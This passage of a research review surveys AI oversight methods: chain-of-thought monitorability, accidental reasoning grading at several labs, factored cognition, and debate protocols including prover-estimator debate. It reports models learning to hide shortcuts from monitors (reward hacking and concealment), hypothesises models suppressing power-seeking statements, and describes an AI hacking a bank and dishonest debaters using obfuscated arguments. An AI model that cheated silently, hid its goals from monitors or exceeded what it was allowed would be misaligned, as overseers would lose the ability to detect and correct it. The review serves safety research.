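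Even weak selection can have a bad result if all the candidates are bad. Suppose every run produces a model that cheats, and one in ten of these models never mentions it. A developer who retrains until the reviewer finds nothing will need ten runs on average and will end up with a model that cheats without mentioning it. If most runs produce honest models, the same procedure will usually select an honest one, but the reviewer's final report will look the same.

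Reasoning habits can also pass from one model to the next. OpenAI sometimes trains new models on the outputs of earlier ones, and Redwood Research worries that the new models may inherit reasoning that is hard to monitor. A reader of its review added that such training could do harm even if the earlier model was easy to monitor, because the new model might learn that its reasoning should look nice.

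### What happened when Google graded reasoning by accident

In October 2026 Google described a small training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts was accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. The run was not part of any model that Google released. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) gives it as an example of why the company doesn't penalise what its models write in their reasoning. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes the details from Google's longer safety report.

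During training, the model used words associated with cheating 61% less often, but features typical of cheating became 26% more common in its solutions. The share of its shortcuts that it didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

These figures allow a rough estimate. Of every 100 shortcuts at the start, about 11 were silent and 89 were open. If the total rose in line with the suspicious features, there were 126 at the end, of which 46 were silent and 80 were open. Silent shortcuts would then have quadrupled, while open ones fell by only a tenth. That is a much smaller fall than 61%, so the model may also have become less explicit about the shortcuts it still mentioned. The estimate depends on the suspicious features, which aren't a count of confirmed cheating. Still, a developer who tracked only the vocabulary would have concluded that the penalty was working very well.

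Google also looked at a comparable run in which the grader could no longer see the reasoning. The model kept mentioning its shortcuts about as often as before. This is good evidence that the direct pressure caused the silence, and it agrees with what Baker and colleagues found. The effect could be quite different in size in a much larger run.

### OpenAI's accidental grading

OpenAI made a similar mistake when training models that it did release, and disclosed it in May 2026. During some of that training, the language models that graded attempts could see the chain of thought. For GPT-5.4 Thinking, the affected grader scored 1.5% of the attempts. OpenAI discovered this after building a system that scans training runs for such errors.

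Redwood Research, which saw a draft of the disclosure, describes two arguments that the mistake did little damage. The first is that access to the reasoning had no easily measured effect on the scores the graders gave. The second is that the models' results on OpenAI's general test of monitorability stayed fairly constant over the affected stages. OpenAI also retrained GPT-5.4 Instant and found its result on that test unaffected, but didn't repeat the training of GPT-5.4 Thinking.

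The reviewer at Redwood Research mostly agreed, and wrote that the evidence removed 80% of the extra concern the mistake would otherwise have caused. The remaining concern is about effects too small or too specific for the measurements to detect. To judge whether the reasoning influenced a grader, OpenAI compared graders that could see the reasoning with graders that couldn't. But two graders that can't see it may also disagree, perhaps 3% of the time, just because their instructions are worded differently, so the comparison could miss a 1% influence.

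A 1% influence might matter over a long enough training run. Redwood Research guesses that the whole run could have involved ten trillion tokens. If an affected grader scored 1.5% of those tokens and the reasoning changed 1% of its verdicts, up to 1.5 billion tokens of training would have put pressure on the reasoning.

The review gives an example of damage that OpenAI's tests might miss. Suppose the model wrote that it wanted power for itself in one in a thousand of the affected attempts, or about 15 in every million attempts overall, and the grader marked it down. The model could learn to stop writing such things without otherwise changing its reasoning, so its monitorability score wouldn't change. OpenAI's staff told Redwood Research that they considered this unlikely but couldn't share their reasons. The review estimates a roughly 3% chance that the training suppressed any worrying statements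 of this kind.

Such a model would probably still be detectable when it tried to do something harmful, because its reasoning about actions would be intact. But the developer would lose the early warning, and might release the model or train the next one on its outputs without having seen the evidence of bad goals.

OpenAI also ran experiments in which it deliberately graded the reasoning. All but one of these put pressure on more samples than the accident had in any released model, and they did not change the properties OpenAI tested, such as how confident the reasoning sounds. This is reassuring about those properties, but rare admissions might disappear at a different rate.

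### Why the two cases might differ

The difference is probably due mainly to how the graders used the reasoning they saw. Google penalized shortcuts, and the reasoning often revealed them, so reading it could often change the score. OpenAI's graders seem to have mostly ignored the reasoning. The pressure on a model depends on how often its reasoning changes its reward, so a grader that can see the reasoning but never uses it puts no pressure on the model.

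Google also measured mentions of the exact behaviour it had penalised, while OpenAI relied on a general score. A change confined to one subject could be obvious in Google's measurement but invisible in OpenAI's. OpenAI's case does not show that accidental grading is harmless, nor does Google's show that 1.5% of attempts is enough to ruin a model's reasoning.

For the same reason, the effect of Anthropic's accidents is hard to judge from the published percentages. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* reports that a technical error exposed about 8% of the chains of thought to the reward function during the training of Claude Mythos, and also affected Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. That is a larger share than in OpenAI's case, but its effect depends on how much the exposed text influenced the rewards. An earlier error exposed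 far fewer of Opus 4.6's chains of thought near the end of its training, and a miscommunication led to exposure in Opus 4.

The repetition is more worrying than any single percentage. These companies had reasons to avoid grading the reasoning but did it anyway, and in some cases didn't notice for several models. A safety case that assumes the reasoning was not graded therefore needs evidence from training records, such as the results of OpenAI's scanner, as well as a statement of company policy.

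### When reinforcement learning makes reasoning easier to monitor

Reinforcement learning doesn't always make reasoning less informative. In *Monitorability as a Free Gift*, Xiong, Chen and Lakkaraju (2026) trained two small open models of about 1.5 billion and 4 billion weights, rewarding only correct answers and the right format. They then planted hints in test questions and had another model judge from the reasoning whether a hint had influenced the answer.

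The main score multiplies the share of influenced answers that the reviewer catches by the share of uninfluenced answers that it clears. A reviewer that catches 80% and clears 90% scores 0.72, one that guesses by coin toss scores about 0.25, and one that flags everything scores zero.

The table gives the average gains for both models on science, code and some general questions. The middle column is the best improvement during the first 300 training steps, and the last column is the further change over the next 500.

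| Training data | Gain in first 300 steps | Further change |
|---|---|---|
| Following instructions | 0.17 | 0.03 |
| Everything combined | 0.15 | 0.09 |
| Code | 0.11 | 0.04 |
| Mathematics | 0.11 | −0.04 |
| Science | 0.06 | 0.00 |

Most of the improvement came early, and its size depended heavily on the training data. Training on science data made the larger model's reasoning considerably less monitorable on the code tests and on tests for deliberate underperformance. Training on instruction following helped most consistently, including when Xiong and colleagues added it after other training. In that experiment, the larger model's score peaked at 0.64, compared with 0.54 without the instruction data.

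Models didn't reliably become more monitorable as they became more capable. Xiong and colleagues attribute the gains in monitorability mainly to the models settling into a narrower range of responses and paying more attention to the prompt. They didn't find that the answers had come to depend more on the reasoning. In Korbak and colleagues' terms, training seems to have increased the models' propensity to write informative reasoning but not their need to write it. Later training could remove that propensity, and the maths results suggest that it sometimes does so within a few hundred steps.

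### Whether models can control what they write

Training can reshape a model's reasoning, but a model might also alter it deliberately because somebody is reading it. In March 2026, OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* tested whether models could do this. It combined more than 13,000 ordinary test problems with instructions about the reasoning, such as writing it only in lowercase letters. The 13 models' compliance rates ranged from 0.1% to 15.4%. The models often wrote in their reasoning that they were breaking the instruction, then kept breaking it.

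Larger models had somewhat more control, and models had less when they reasoned for longer. In one open model with 7 billion weights, reinforcement learning on mathematics cut control by more than a factor of ten. Telling the models about the monitoring raised their scores slightly. Automatically optimised prompts raised them further on the instructions used for optimisation, but the improvement didn't carry over well to new kinds of instruction.

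OpenAI found this reassuring, since a model that can't follow a simple instruction about its reasoning may not be able to hide a plan there either. It also acknowledged that a model with a motive to evade review might behave differently from one obeying a user, and that the tests covered only a few kinds of control. Low control also gives no protection against direct training pressure on the reasoning, because training can change how a model reasons even if the model can't do so at will.

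The reassurance didn't last long. Cheng reports that Gemini 3.1 Pro has more control over its reasoning than any current model. Nobody knew this when Google released it because the test didn't exist yet. *Astra is hard to monitor* (2026) describes GPT-6 Astra as much better than its predecessor at controlling its chain of thought. OpenAI attributes the change to greater ability and says it put no direct pressure on the reasoning. The same post notes that another cause could be pretraining data, which may now contain many accounts of how AI companies monitor their models.

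In its November study, OpenAI tried to separate the causes. It used two imperfect proxies for monitorability, a model's control over its reasoning and its performance without written reasoning. The study found that reinforcement learning and training on model-generated data can increase control, whereas reinforcement learning reduced control in the March experiment. These results may not conflict, because the March experiment trained a small model on mathematics alone, and the November study doesn't imply that every kind of reinforcement learning has the same effect.

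The training tasks may determine the direction of the change, as they did for Xiong and colleagues. Practice in following instructions made reasoning more informative in their tests, but it might also make a model better at following instructions about its reasoning, which is the ability OpenAI measures as control. The same training would then make honest models easier to monitor and dishonest ones better at evading the monitor. A developer would need to test both informativeness and control to notice.

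Pretraining also creates selection pressure, because developers prefer designs that lower perplexity, a measure of how uncertain a model is about the next token. A perplexity of 8 means that the model is, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among eight equally likely tokens. *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (draganover, 2026) adds to OpenAI's evidence that models with lower perplexity do more reasoning without writing it out. A developer that picks the design with the lowest perplexity is therefore also selecting for unwritten reasoning, intentionally or not. In the post, draganover asks leading companies to publish how perplexity and unwritten reasoning are related in their models, as OpenAI has done.

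### Whether to grade the reasoning

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include several of the leading AI companies, made four recommendations in an issue brief in January 2026:

- Developers should create standard tests of monitorability, run them on their leading models and publish the results where appropriate.
- All else equal, they should not train chains of thought to "look nice".
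- All else equal, they should prefer architectures that need written reasoning for long sequences of steps, until other ways of understanding models provide as much insight.
- They should treat monitorability as a key safety feature, and might give up a small gain in ability if it would make the reasoning much harder to read.

Because of the second recommendation, the Forum chose not to recommend that companies publish their models' internal reasoning, which might put them under pressure to tidy it up. This protects the evidence but leaves outsiders dependent on the company's account of it. The first and last recommendations also create some selection pressure, since a developer that chooses between training methods by their monitorability scores may end up with a model that does well on the tests and worse elsewhere. Keeping some tests out of those decisions would help reveal such a gap.

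The Forum accepted that future research might show the opposite policy, process supervision, to be the right approach even if it makes reasoning less monitorable. Process supervision means rewarding a model for the steps of its reasoning as well as for its result. Its supporters hope it will improve behaviour, since a model rewarded only for results may learn to reach them by bad means. If supervision made a model honest, a developer could accept losing some of its ability to detect dishonesty.

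Developers can't easily tell whether supervising a model's reasoning has worked. After a developer has penalised signs of cheating in the reasoning, their absence is weak evidence of honesty. Google could tell that shortcuts had become more common because it also examined the solutions. A developer with such an independent check can often grade the behaviour directly and leave the reasoning ungraded. Without one, the developer can't tell whether the model has stopped cheating or has only stopped revealing it in its reasoning. For now, leaving the reasoning ungraded is therefore the better default, at least for models whose work is hard to check.

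When a monitor catches a model exploiting a flawed test, the developer can fix the test instead of penalizing the reasoning that revealed the exploit. The exploit then earns no reward, whether or not it appears in the reasoning. This is safer, but it still creates selection pressure, because developers will fix the flaws that appear in models' reasoning and miss some that don't, and exploiting the missed flaws will still be rewarded.

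Bakker and Anwar (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, propose rewarding a chain of thought for containing information about the model's own output, measured as mutual information. The method uses no monitor and no labels for good or bad behaviour, so the model can't earn a reward by making its reasoning look harmless to a particular monitor. They tested it on three models that researchers had deliberately altered to make their reasoning less informative, in one case by training against a monitor, and monitorability improved in all three. In other models, the method helped monitors predict unsafe responses.

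These results suggest that a blanket rule against training the reasoning is too broad. But mutual information can be high even when people can't understand the text, as the hidden codes in concept bottlenecks show. A developer using the method would therefore have to check that human readers, and reviewers not involved in the training, also got better at predicting what the model would do. The developer would also have to repeat those checks after any later training, which could undo the improvement.

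## Factored cognition: checking many small pieces of work

When a job is too large for a reviewer to understand, a developer could use factored cognition, which means splitting the job into pieces that a reviewer can understand completely and giving each piece to a different worker. *Factored Cognition*, a project page by the research nonprofit Ought, describes it as solving difficult problems with small contributions from workers who mostly lack context and don't know the big picture.

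Ought explains the idea with a thought experiment. A person with a computer can answer some questions in 15 minutes. Suppose that during those 15 minutes she can delegate up to 100 tasks to very fast copies of herself, each of whom also experiences 15 minutes and returns an answer immediately. If each copy delegates to 100 copies of its own, the group has 10,101 members and does about 2,500 hours of work, which is more than a year of full-time work, although each member spends no more than 15 minutes on the question.

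The members affect one another and the final answer only through the messages they exchange, so the messages together form a chokepoint. Each message is also much easier to check than the whole job. But checking the messages makes the system safe only if the last of the five premises is true, that a whole is safe when every part has passed its check.

### One question as a tree

Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018), in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, work through the choice between two designs for a city's transit system. A shortened version of their tree looks like this:

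```
Which transit design is better?
├── Which would be more useful?
│   ├── Which passengers would each serve well or badly?
│   ├── How many people would each carry?
│   └── How often would each be late or out of service?
├── Which would cost less?
│   ├── What would each cost to build?
│   │   └── What did comparable projects cost?
│   └── What would each cost to maintain?
└── What risks does each design have?
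```

A worker at the bottom might answer that comparable tram lines cost $80 million a kilometre. The worker above multiplies this by 15 kilometres, adds $300 million for a tunnel and passes a total of $1.5 billion up the tree. A reviewer can check the first answer against public records and the second with a calculator, without knowing anything about the rest of the tree.

The top of the tree is harder to review because somebody has to decide how many minutes of waiting time justify another $100 million, and no record contains the right answer. Christiano and colleagues acknowledge that combining the answers takes value judgments like this.

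Some tasks involve more data than fits in a short message. Ought's *A taxonomy of approaches to capability amplification* handles these with pointers, which stand for data that a worker can pass on without reading. In the question "What is [300] * [5019]?", the brackets mark the two numbers as separate messages. The worker sees that the task is a multiplication and can send the numbers to someone who can multiply them. Similarly, a group can sort a list of a million entries even though no member sees the whole list.

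### Training a model on the combined answers

Answering every question with thousands of workers would be far too slow, so Christiano and colleagues proposed using the tree to train a single model. In their method, iterated amplification, a person receives a question and asks the current model a few sub-questions. She combines its replies into an answer, and the model learns to give that answer directly. At first the model's replies are useless, so it learns only what the person can answer alone. Once it can answer simple questions, she can use its replies to answer slightly harder ones, which it then learns too.

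They tested this on five artificial tasks. One resembles the trail of lockers, with 64 lockers each containing the number of another. To find where 37 moves lead, the questioner asks where 18 moves lead, asks where 18 more lead from there, and looks up the last move. The model learned all five tasks almost as fast as a model trained on the correct answers, but used about twice the computation per question. It needed between 6,000 and 24,000 demonstrations of how to split a question or combine the replies, whereas ordinary training needed tens of millions of correct answers.

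The 2018 experiment used tiny problems. A hand-written algorithm split them up, so the results show that a model can learn from a good split, but not that people can find one for a transit system.

The method has another drawback for oversight. Christiano and colleagues write that the tree serves only to generate training data, and that the finished model may solve the task in a totally different way. A developer who checked every message during training therefore has no messages to check once the model is in use. Ought's *Factored Cognition* primer later placed more emphasis on systems that keep the task split up and let people supervise each reasoning step directly. Such a system keeps its chokepoint, but it has to run every step each time it is used.

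### Low-bandwidth oversight

Even a short message can do damage if it persuades the worker who reads it to stop cooperating. The message might contain a misleading philosophical argument or a threat, and a persuaded worker can pass it on to others. Christiano discusses this danger in *Universality and security amplification*. Extra copies of the same worker wouldn't help, since the message that persuaded one would persuade the others.

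One proposal is to make messages so small that people can vet the possible contents. Saunders (2018) calls this low-bandwidth oversight in *Understanding Iterated Distillation and Amplification*. It resembles the low-bandwidth oracle, except that the restriction applies to everything the workers read, including messages from one another.

Christiano felt fairly safe assuming that 10⁸ possible questions (about 27 bits) would contain no successful attack on a careful worker, but quite unsafe assuming this of 10³⁰ (about 100 bits). Saunders converts this range to 10 to 38 words of typical English, or 6 to 24 pixels of a coarse grey image. By comparison, a team of AI agents exchanging 1,000-token messages has an interface of up to 15,600 bits.

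Christiano thought it practical to test whether a random sample of 10⁸ questions contained an attack. Ten people each producing a question every 30 seconds would generate about two million in a year. He guessed that people deliberately searching for dangerous questions would find them 10 to 1,000 times as often as random sampling would.

The scheme also requires sub-questions to be simpler than the questions they come from, or splitting would never bring a task down to the vetted size. Christiano measured the complexity of a question *Q* as −log µ(*Q*), where µ(*Q*) is the probability that he would produce *Q* if somebody asked him for a random question. Half the time, he would do this by thinking of a random larger question and taking one of its sub-questions. If each larger question has *N* sub-questions, then

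µ(*Q′*) ≥ (µ(*Q*₁) + µ(*Q*₂) + …) / 2*N*

where *Q*₁, *Q*₂ and so on are all the questions that could lead to *Q′*. "When did [a] happen?" could come from a question about the causes of the Great Depression or one about the effects of the Spanish flu. The sub-question is simpler than its parent if the parent accounts for less than 1/(2*N*) of the sum in brackets. With 16 sub-questions, each must therefore discard about five bits of information about its parent. Christiano didn't think this was the right definition of complexity, but it shows why splitting might help.

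### What small messages give up

If a worker can receive only a fixed set of messages, a table listing the worker's response to each one could replace the worker. Saunders concludes that low-bandwidth oversight can do a task only if some very large number of look-ups in such a table could do it.

Translation is a difficult case. A fluent speaker of French and English can translate a sentence without being able to explain how, and uses the whole sentence to do it. If each worker sees only a few words, the group can't use that skill. Christiano accepted this loss. He expected that, after enough splitting, the group might be left with advice like "consult a dictionary." He hoped the group could make up for some of the loss by learning to use outside sources, including human translators.

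Wei Dai's *Can corrigibility be learned safely?* argues that the losses wouldn't be limited to skills such as translation. Understanding what somebody means by a request, and knowing how to help while leaving that person in control, may also depend on knowledge that people can't put into words. Workers who each see only a fragment might then take requests too literally without noticing. In the discussion below the essay, Wei Dai gives the example of an AI system that hacks into a bank after its user asks it to make some money.

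One commenter in that discussion calls this incompetence, since the system wasn't trying to escape correction, and expects a competent system to avoid it easily. For someone reviewing the messages, though, whether the hack counts as incompetence matters less than whether it is visible in any of them. The whole conversation might make it obvious that the user objects to theft even though no single fragment shows it.

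Saunders became more nervous about the approach, although he remained somewhat optimistic about further work. He also saw why people might overrate it. They imagine the version in which a worker has between 15 minutes and a day and can read whatever fits in that time, which is easy to picture and might be feasible, but they assume it is as secure as the version with tiny messages.

### Experiments with split tasks

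Ought began with human workers. Its *Progress update* (2018) introduces Relay, an experiment meant to show how people divide work when they don't have to use questions and answers. Participants collaborated on programming puzzles, which are a favourable test because anybody can check the final answer and much of the progress is in the code itself.

In January 2020 Ought reported a test that was closer to oversight. Participants judged arguments for claims about film reviews, but each person saw only one step of an argument, without the review or the other steps. They could tell some valid arguments from invalid ones, because arguments for false claims sometimes contained an implausible step. An argument whose steps all looked plausible on their own would have passed.

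In 2021, Jeff Wu and colleagues at OpenAI applied the idea to whole books in *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback*. A version of GPT-3 summarised short passages, then summarised groups of those summaries, and so on until one summary covered the book. The people who trained it could judge each small summary without reading the book. Readers who knew the books rated 5% of the final summaries six out of seven, about the average for human-written summaries, and another 15% five out of seven. The summaries often read like lists of events. Splitting the work naturally causes this, because a worker summarising chapter 2 can't know that a broken clock in it will matter in chapter 30.

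In *Iterated Decomposition* (2023), Justin Reppert and colleagues at Ought had a developer improve how tasks were split into steps. When a language model gave a wrong answer about a scientific paper, the developer looked through the steps, found the one that had failed and reworked it, often by splitting it further. This was possible only because the intermediate steps were visible. Compared with simpler prompts, accuracy rose from 25% to 65% on describing the placebo in a medical trial, from 53% to 70% on judging whether participants had followed their treatment, and from 38% to 69% on questions about language-processing papers.

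In the same year, Ansh Radhakrishnan and colleagues at Anthropic tested whether splitting also makes reasoning more faithful, in *Question Decomposition Improves the Faithfulness of Model-Generated Reasoning*. They had a model answer each sub-question in a separate context, where it couldn't see the original question. This made it harder for the model to settle on an answer first and then adjust the steps to fit. In their tests, the reasoning was considerably more faithful than an ordinary chain of thought, but it kept only part of the accuracy that a chain of thought adds.

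These models are several generations old, so the accuracy figures are weak evidence about current systems. The trade-off probably remains, since a model that can see the whole problem has information that a model with one fragment lacks. Developers may now have less reason to accept it. In 2021 a model had to read a novel in pieces because the whole book didn't fit into its input. Splitting the book doesn't help a model that can read it all at once, so oversight is the only benefit left for the developer.

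### Errors multiply

If a task takes 1,000 steps and each step goes right 99.9% of the time, all of them go right only about 37% of the time. With a million such steps, all of them would practically never go right.

Repeating each step helps a great deal if the mistakes are independent. If three workers do every step and the majority decides, a step fails only when at least two of them are wrong, which happens about three times in a million. The chance of completing all 1,000 steps rises to 99.7%.

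Elliot Meyerson and colleagues took this much further in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025). Their task was the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves discs between three pegs and may never put a larger disc on a smaller one. With 20 discs, the shortest solution has 1,048,575 moves. Each call to a language model proposed a single move, and the software repeated the call until one move led the others by a set number of votes. The system made every move correctly.

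Accumulating errors are therefore not a fundamental obstacle. But the puzzle is about as well suited to splitting as a task can be. The researchers supplied the method for choosing moves, each worker needed to know only the current position and the previous move, and every move had exactly one right answer. By contrast, three workers estimating the cost of a tunnel may all rely on the same outdated report, and voting can't correct a mistake they share.

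Voting also protects against accidental errors but not against an attacker. If a planted instruction fools a model in one call, it will probably fool the same model in the next two. If all the workers are copies of one untrustworthy model, they may agree on a harmful step for the same reason they agree on a correct one.

### Harmless pieces that add up to harm

Suppose three AI workers each write a small part of a web service. The first makes the login page send the user's name and password to the server, as login pages do. The second makes the server keep a copy of every request for debugging. The third makes the server send these copies to an outside company that analyses faults. A reviewer who sees each change separately could reasonably approve all three, and the outside company would then receive every user's password.

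Deliberately harmful sequences of tool calls work the same way, but here nobody needs to intend harm. In a more abstract example from Christiano, a group of helpful workers asks "What does the user want?" and receives a description of the user's values. It then asks another worker which behaviour is best according to those values. Both questions sound innocent, but the description is bound to be slightly wrong. Because the second worker has been told to pursue the values as described, it may treat the user's attempts at correction as an obstacle. A contributor to the discussion of Wei Dai's essay describes the general problem this way: "A giant organization made of aligned agents can be unaligned." The contributor recommends asking what to do given a best guess about the user's values, which reminds the worker that the guess may need correcting.

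A reviewer can reduce this danger by checking the combined work as well as each piece. In the web service, that would mean following one password from the login page to wherever it ends up. This works when somebody knows which property of the whole to check. A reviewer who has to look for any harmful interaction among 1,000 changes faces 499,500 pairs and more than 166 million groups of three, and loses most of the effort that splitting the work was supposed to save.

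### Obfuscated arguments

An argument can also be wrong even when nobody can find the faulty piece. Elizabeth Barnes and Paul Christiano encountered this problem in 2020 while testing debate, a method that Geoffrey Irving, Christiano and Dario Amodei had proposed two years earlier. In debate, two AI models argue for opposite answers in front of a human judge. One splits its argument into smaller claims, the other picks a claim to dispute, and they continue with only that claim until the judge can settle it.

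For example, one model may write a large change to a program, and the other may claim that a function in it returns a wrong value. Their dispute narrows to a single library call, and then to which version of the library is installed. The judge can look that up in seconds without reading the program. Researchers hoped that the honest side would always steer the debate to any flaw, so that the judge could tell from one short path whether to trust the whole tree.

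In *Debate update*, Barnes and Christiano used people as both debaters and judges, mostly on physics questions. They fixed several problems. For example, a dishonest debater could use a series of true claims to give a false impression, so they let the other side dispute whether the claims supported the conclusion. But they found no fix for the problem they named obfuscated arguments.

The number RSA-2048 is a simple example. It has 617 digits and is the product of two primes that nobody knows. A fast test proves that it isn't prime, so both debaters know that it has factors. The dishonest debater nevertheless says that it has none, and supports this with two claims, that it has no prime factor below some number *X* and that it has none above *X*. At least one of these claims must be false, but the honest debater can't tell which without learning something about the factors. Splitting the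 range again doesn't help, because the false claim is just as hard to find among the smaller ranges.

A judge might learn to distrust this particular trick, but Barnes and Christiano were worried because they could build obfuscated arguments for all the physics questions they had been studying, and these looked like honest ones. To build one, the debater starts with a false answer and picks a related claim that an honest person might make and that has about an even chance of being true. The debater argues for that claim, then repeats. After ten rounds, roughly five of the claims will be false. The debater doesn't know which five, but can use all ten as support.

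Honest arguments are often just as long and fragile. Barnes and Christiano partly expanded two honest arguments about physics, and each had around 30 claims with less than half the tree complete. To side with the honest debater on a final claim, the judge often had to be at least 99% confident, which Barnes and Christiano considered unreasonable to expect. In both kinds of argument, the judge sees a long chain of plausible steps, with one debater saying the chain holds and the other saying it must be broken somewhere.

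They concluded that people can trust an argument only if a random search would find a flaw when the argument is wrong. If one bad step among 1,000 can ruin the conclusion, a judge who checks 50 steps at random has a 5% chance of finding it. If it takes 100 bad steps to ruin the conclusion, the same judge has a more than 99% chance of finding at least one of them.

*Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* explains why debaters often can't write out the full argument for a reviewer to check step by step. A model may reach its answer through a short computation in its own terms, but the version that people can judge may be too long to write down.

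### Prover-estimator debate

Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, respond by having the second debater, the estimator, judge how likely each claim is to be true instead of finding the flaw. The prover first gives an answer and splits its argument into claims. Once the estimator has assigned probabilities to them, the prover has to show that one of these probabilities is wrong.

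A debate proceeds as follows:

1. The prover answers the main question, and the estimator states the probability that the correct answer is yes.
2. The prover splits the question into a few claims and says whether the estimator's last probability was too high, too low or about right.
3. The estimator gives probabilities for the new claims, including how they depend on one another.
4. The software draws a true or false value for each claim according to those probabilities, and works out what they imply for the question above. The prover gains points if this differs from the estimator's earlier probability in the direction it named, and loses points if it named the wrong direction.
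5. The prover picks one claim, and the process repeats with that claim as the question. In the last round, a human judgment replaces the random draw.

The prover's reward in a round is

*r*ᵏ × *a* × (*v* − *p*)

Here *p* is the estimator's earlier probability and *v* is the value from the draw or the person, 1 for true and 0 for false. The prover sets *a* to +1 to indicate that *p* is too low, −1 that it is too high and 0 that it is about right. Later rounds are worth more because *k* counts down to zero and *r* is less than one. The estimator loses whatever the prover gains.

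Suppose the prover claims that RSA-2048 is prime, and supports this by dividing the possible smaller factors into four ranges and claiming that each range contains no factor. The estimator can determine that the number isn't prime, but not which range contains the factor. It therefore assigns a probability of zero to the main claim and 75% to each of the four claims about ranges, and adds that exactly one of the four is false. These estimates are consistent, so the prover gains nothing by comparing them. If the prover picks a range and bets that 75% is too low, it gains 0.25 three times out of four and loses 0.75 the fourth time, so on average it gains nothing from an argument whose flaw nobody can find.

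### The theorem and its assumptions

The first half of the main theorem concerns an honest prover that can correctly answer every claim in its tree and whose argument is stable (defined below). On nearly all questions, such a prover can expect at least 1/ρᵈ⁺¹ points against any estimator, where *d* is the number of rounds of splitting and ρ measures how fragile the argument is. An estimator that gives a true claim a low probability must at some point contradict itself or the final human judgment, and the prover earns points when it does.

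The second half covers a prover with any strategy, honest or not. There is always an estimator that holds its average reward to at most

(share of questions it answers correctly) / ρᵈ⁺¹ + η

where η is an allowance that shrinks if the estimator uses more computation. With ρ = 4 and three rounds, a prover that always answers correctly can earn at least 1/256 of a point, whereas one that is right half the time can earn at most 1/512 plus the allowance. Training that rewards higher scores should therefore favour correct answers.

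This half is attractive for overseeing more capable systems because the estimator's effort grows with the prover's. The estimator may consult a copy of the prover, so it can use whatever the prover would detect. The effort required includes a factor of 2³𐞥, where *q* is the number of claims in each split. That factor is 4,096 for four claims but about a billion for ten. The proof shows only that a suitable estimator exists. Building one by the proof's method would require knowing the true answers, so in practice training would have to find it.

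Stability is the most restrictive assumption. An argument is ρ-stable if its conclusion has at most a ρε probability of being wrong whenever each claim has at most an ε probability of being wrong. Brown-Cohen and colleagues give the example of a drug that two thirds of the published studies support. A quarter of the supporting studies would have to be wrong before the majority disappeared, so ρ is 4 regardless of the number of studies. In an argument with ten steps that must all be right, ρ is 10.

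The protocol needs this stability condition. If an argument has ten true steps that are all necessary, a dishonest estimator can give each step a probability of 90%, add that exactly one is false, and so give the conclusion a probability of zero. The estimator is completely wrong about the conclusion but only 10 percentage points off on each step, which leaves the prover little to win. The judge can't tell this case from a false argument with one hidden flaw, so the protocol rejects both. A lack of stability therefore makes the protocol less useful but not less safe.

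An earlier preprint, from 2025, had an error in its main theorem caused by its definition of stability. Three researchers who later joined the project found and fixed the error, and the July 2026 version has the corrected proof. This shows that an argument for an oversight method can contain a flaw that its first readers miss.

### How much the reply covers

Stable arguments seem common in empirical science and law, where many pieces of uncertain evidence point the same way. They are rarer in mathematics and software, where one wrong step can break a whole proof or program. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that debaters prove mathematical claims in Lean, a language whose proofs a computer can check, and use debate for the rest. For software, the prover might supply so many tests that no single one matters much. That helps with accidental bugs, but a deliberately planted flaw may be triggered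 only by a secret password that no test contains. The conclusion that the program is safe then depends on a few lines of code.

The paper is purely theoretical and leaves to future work whether language models trained under these rules would behave as the theorem describes. The proof also assumes that the human judges the smallest claims correctly. If people consistently misjudge some kind of claim, training will teach the prover to exploit that. Brown-Cohen and colleagues mention another unsolved problem, that debaters might hide information in the wording of their claims, which would be another case of leakage.

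Finally, the guarantee is an average over questions. By a second theorem, which needs somewhat stronger assumptions, a prover trained to the right equilibrium answers correctly with a probability above 1 − 5ε, where ε reflects how often the assumptions fail and how far training falls short. If ε is 1%, the prover may be wrong on up to 5% of questions. That would be excellent for a research assistant whose mistakes are random. But a scheming model could choose where to make its mistakes, so a payments system that is right 95% of the time could still be wrong about a transfer that empties the account.
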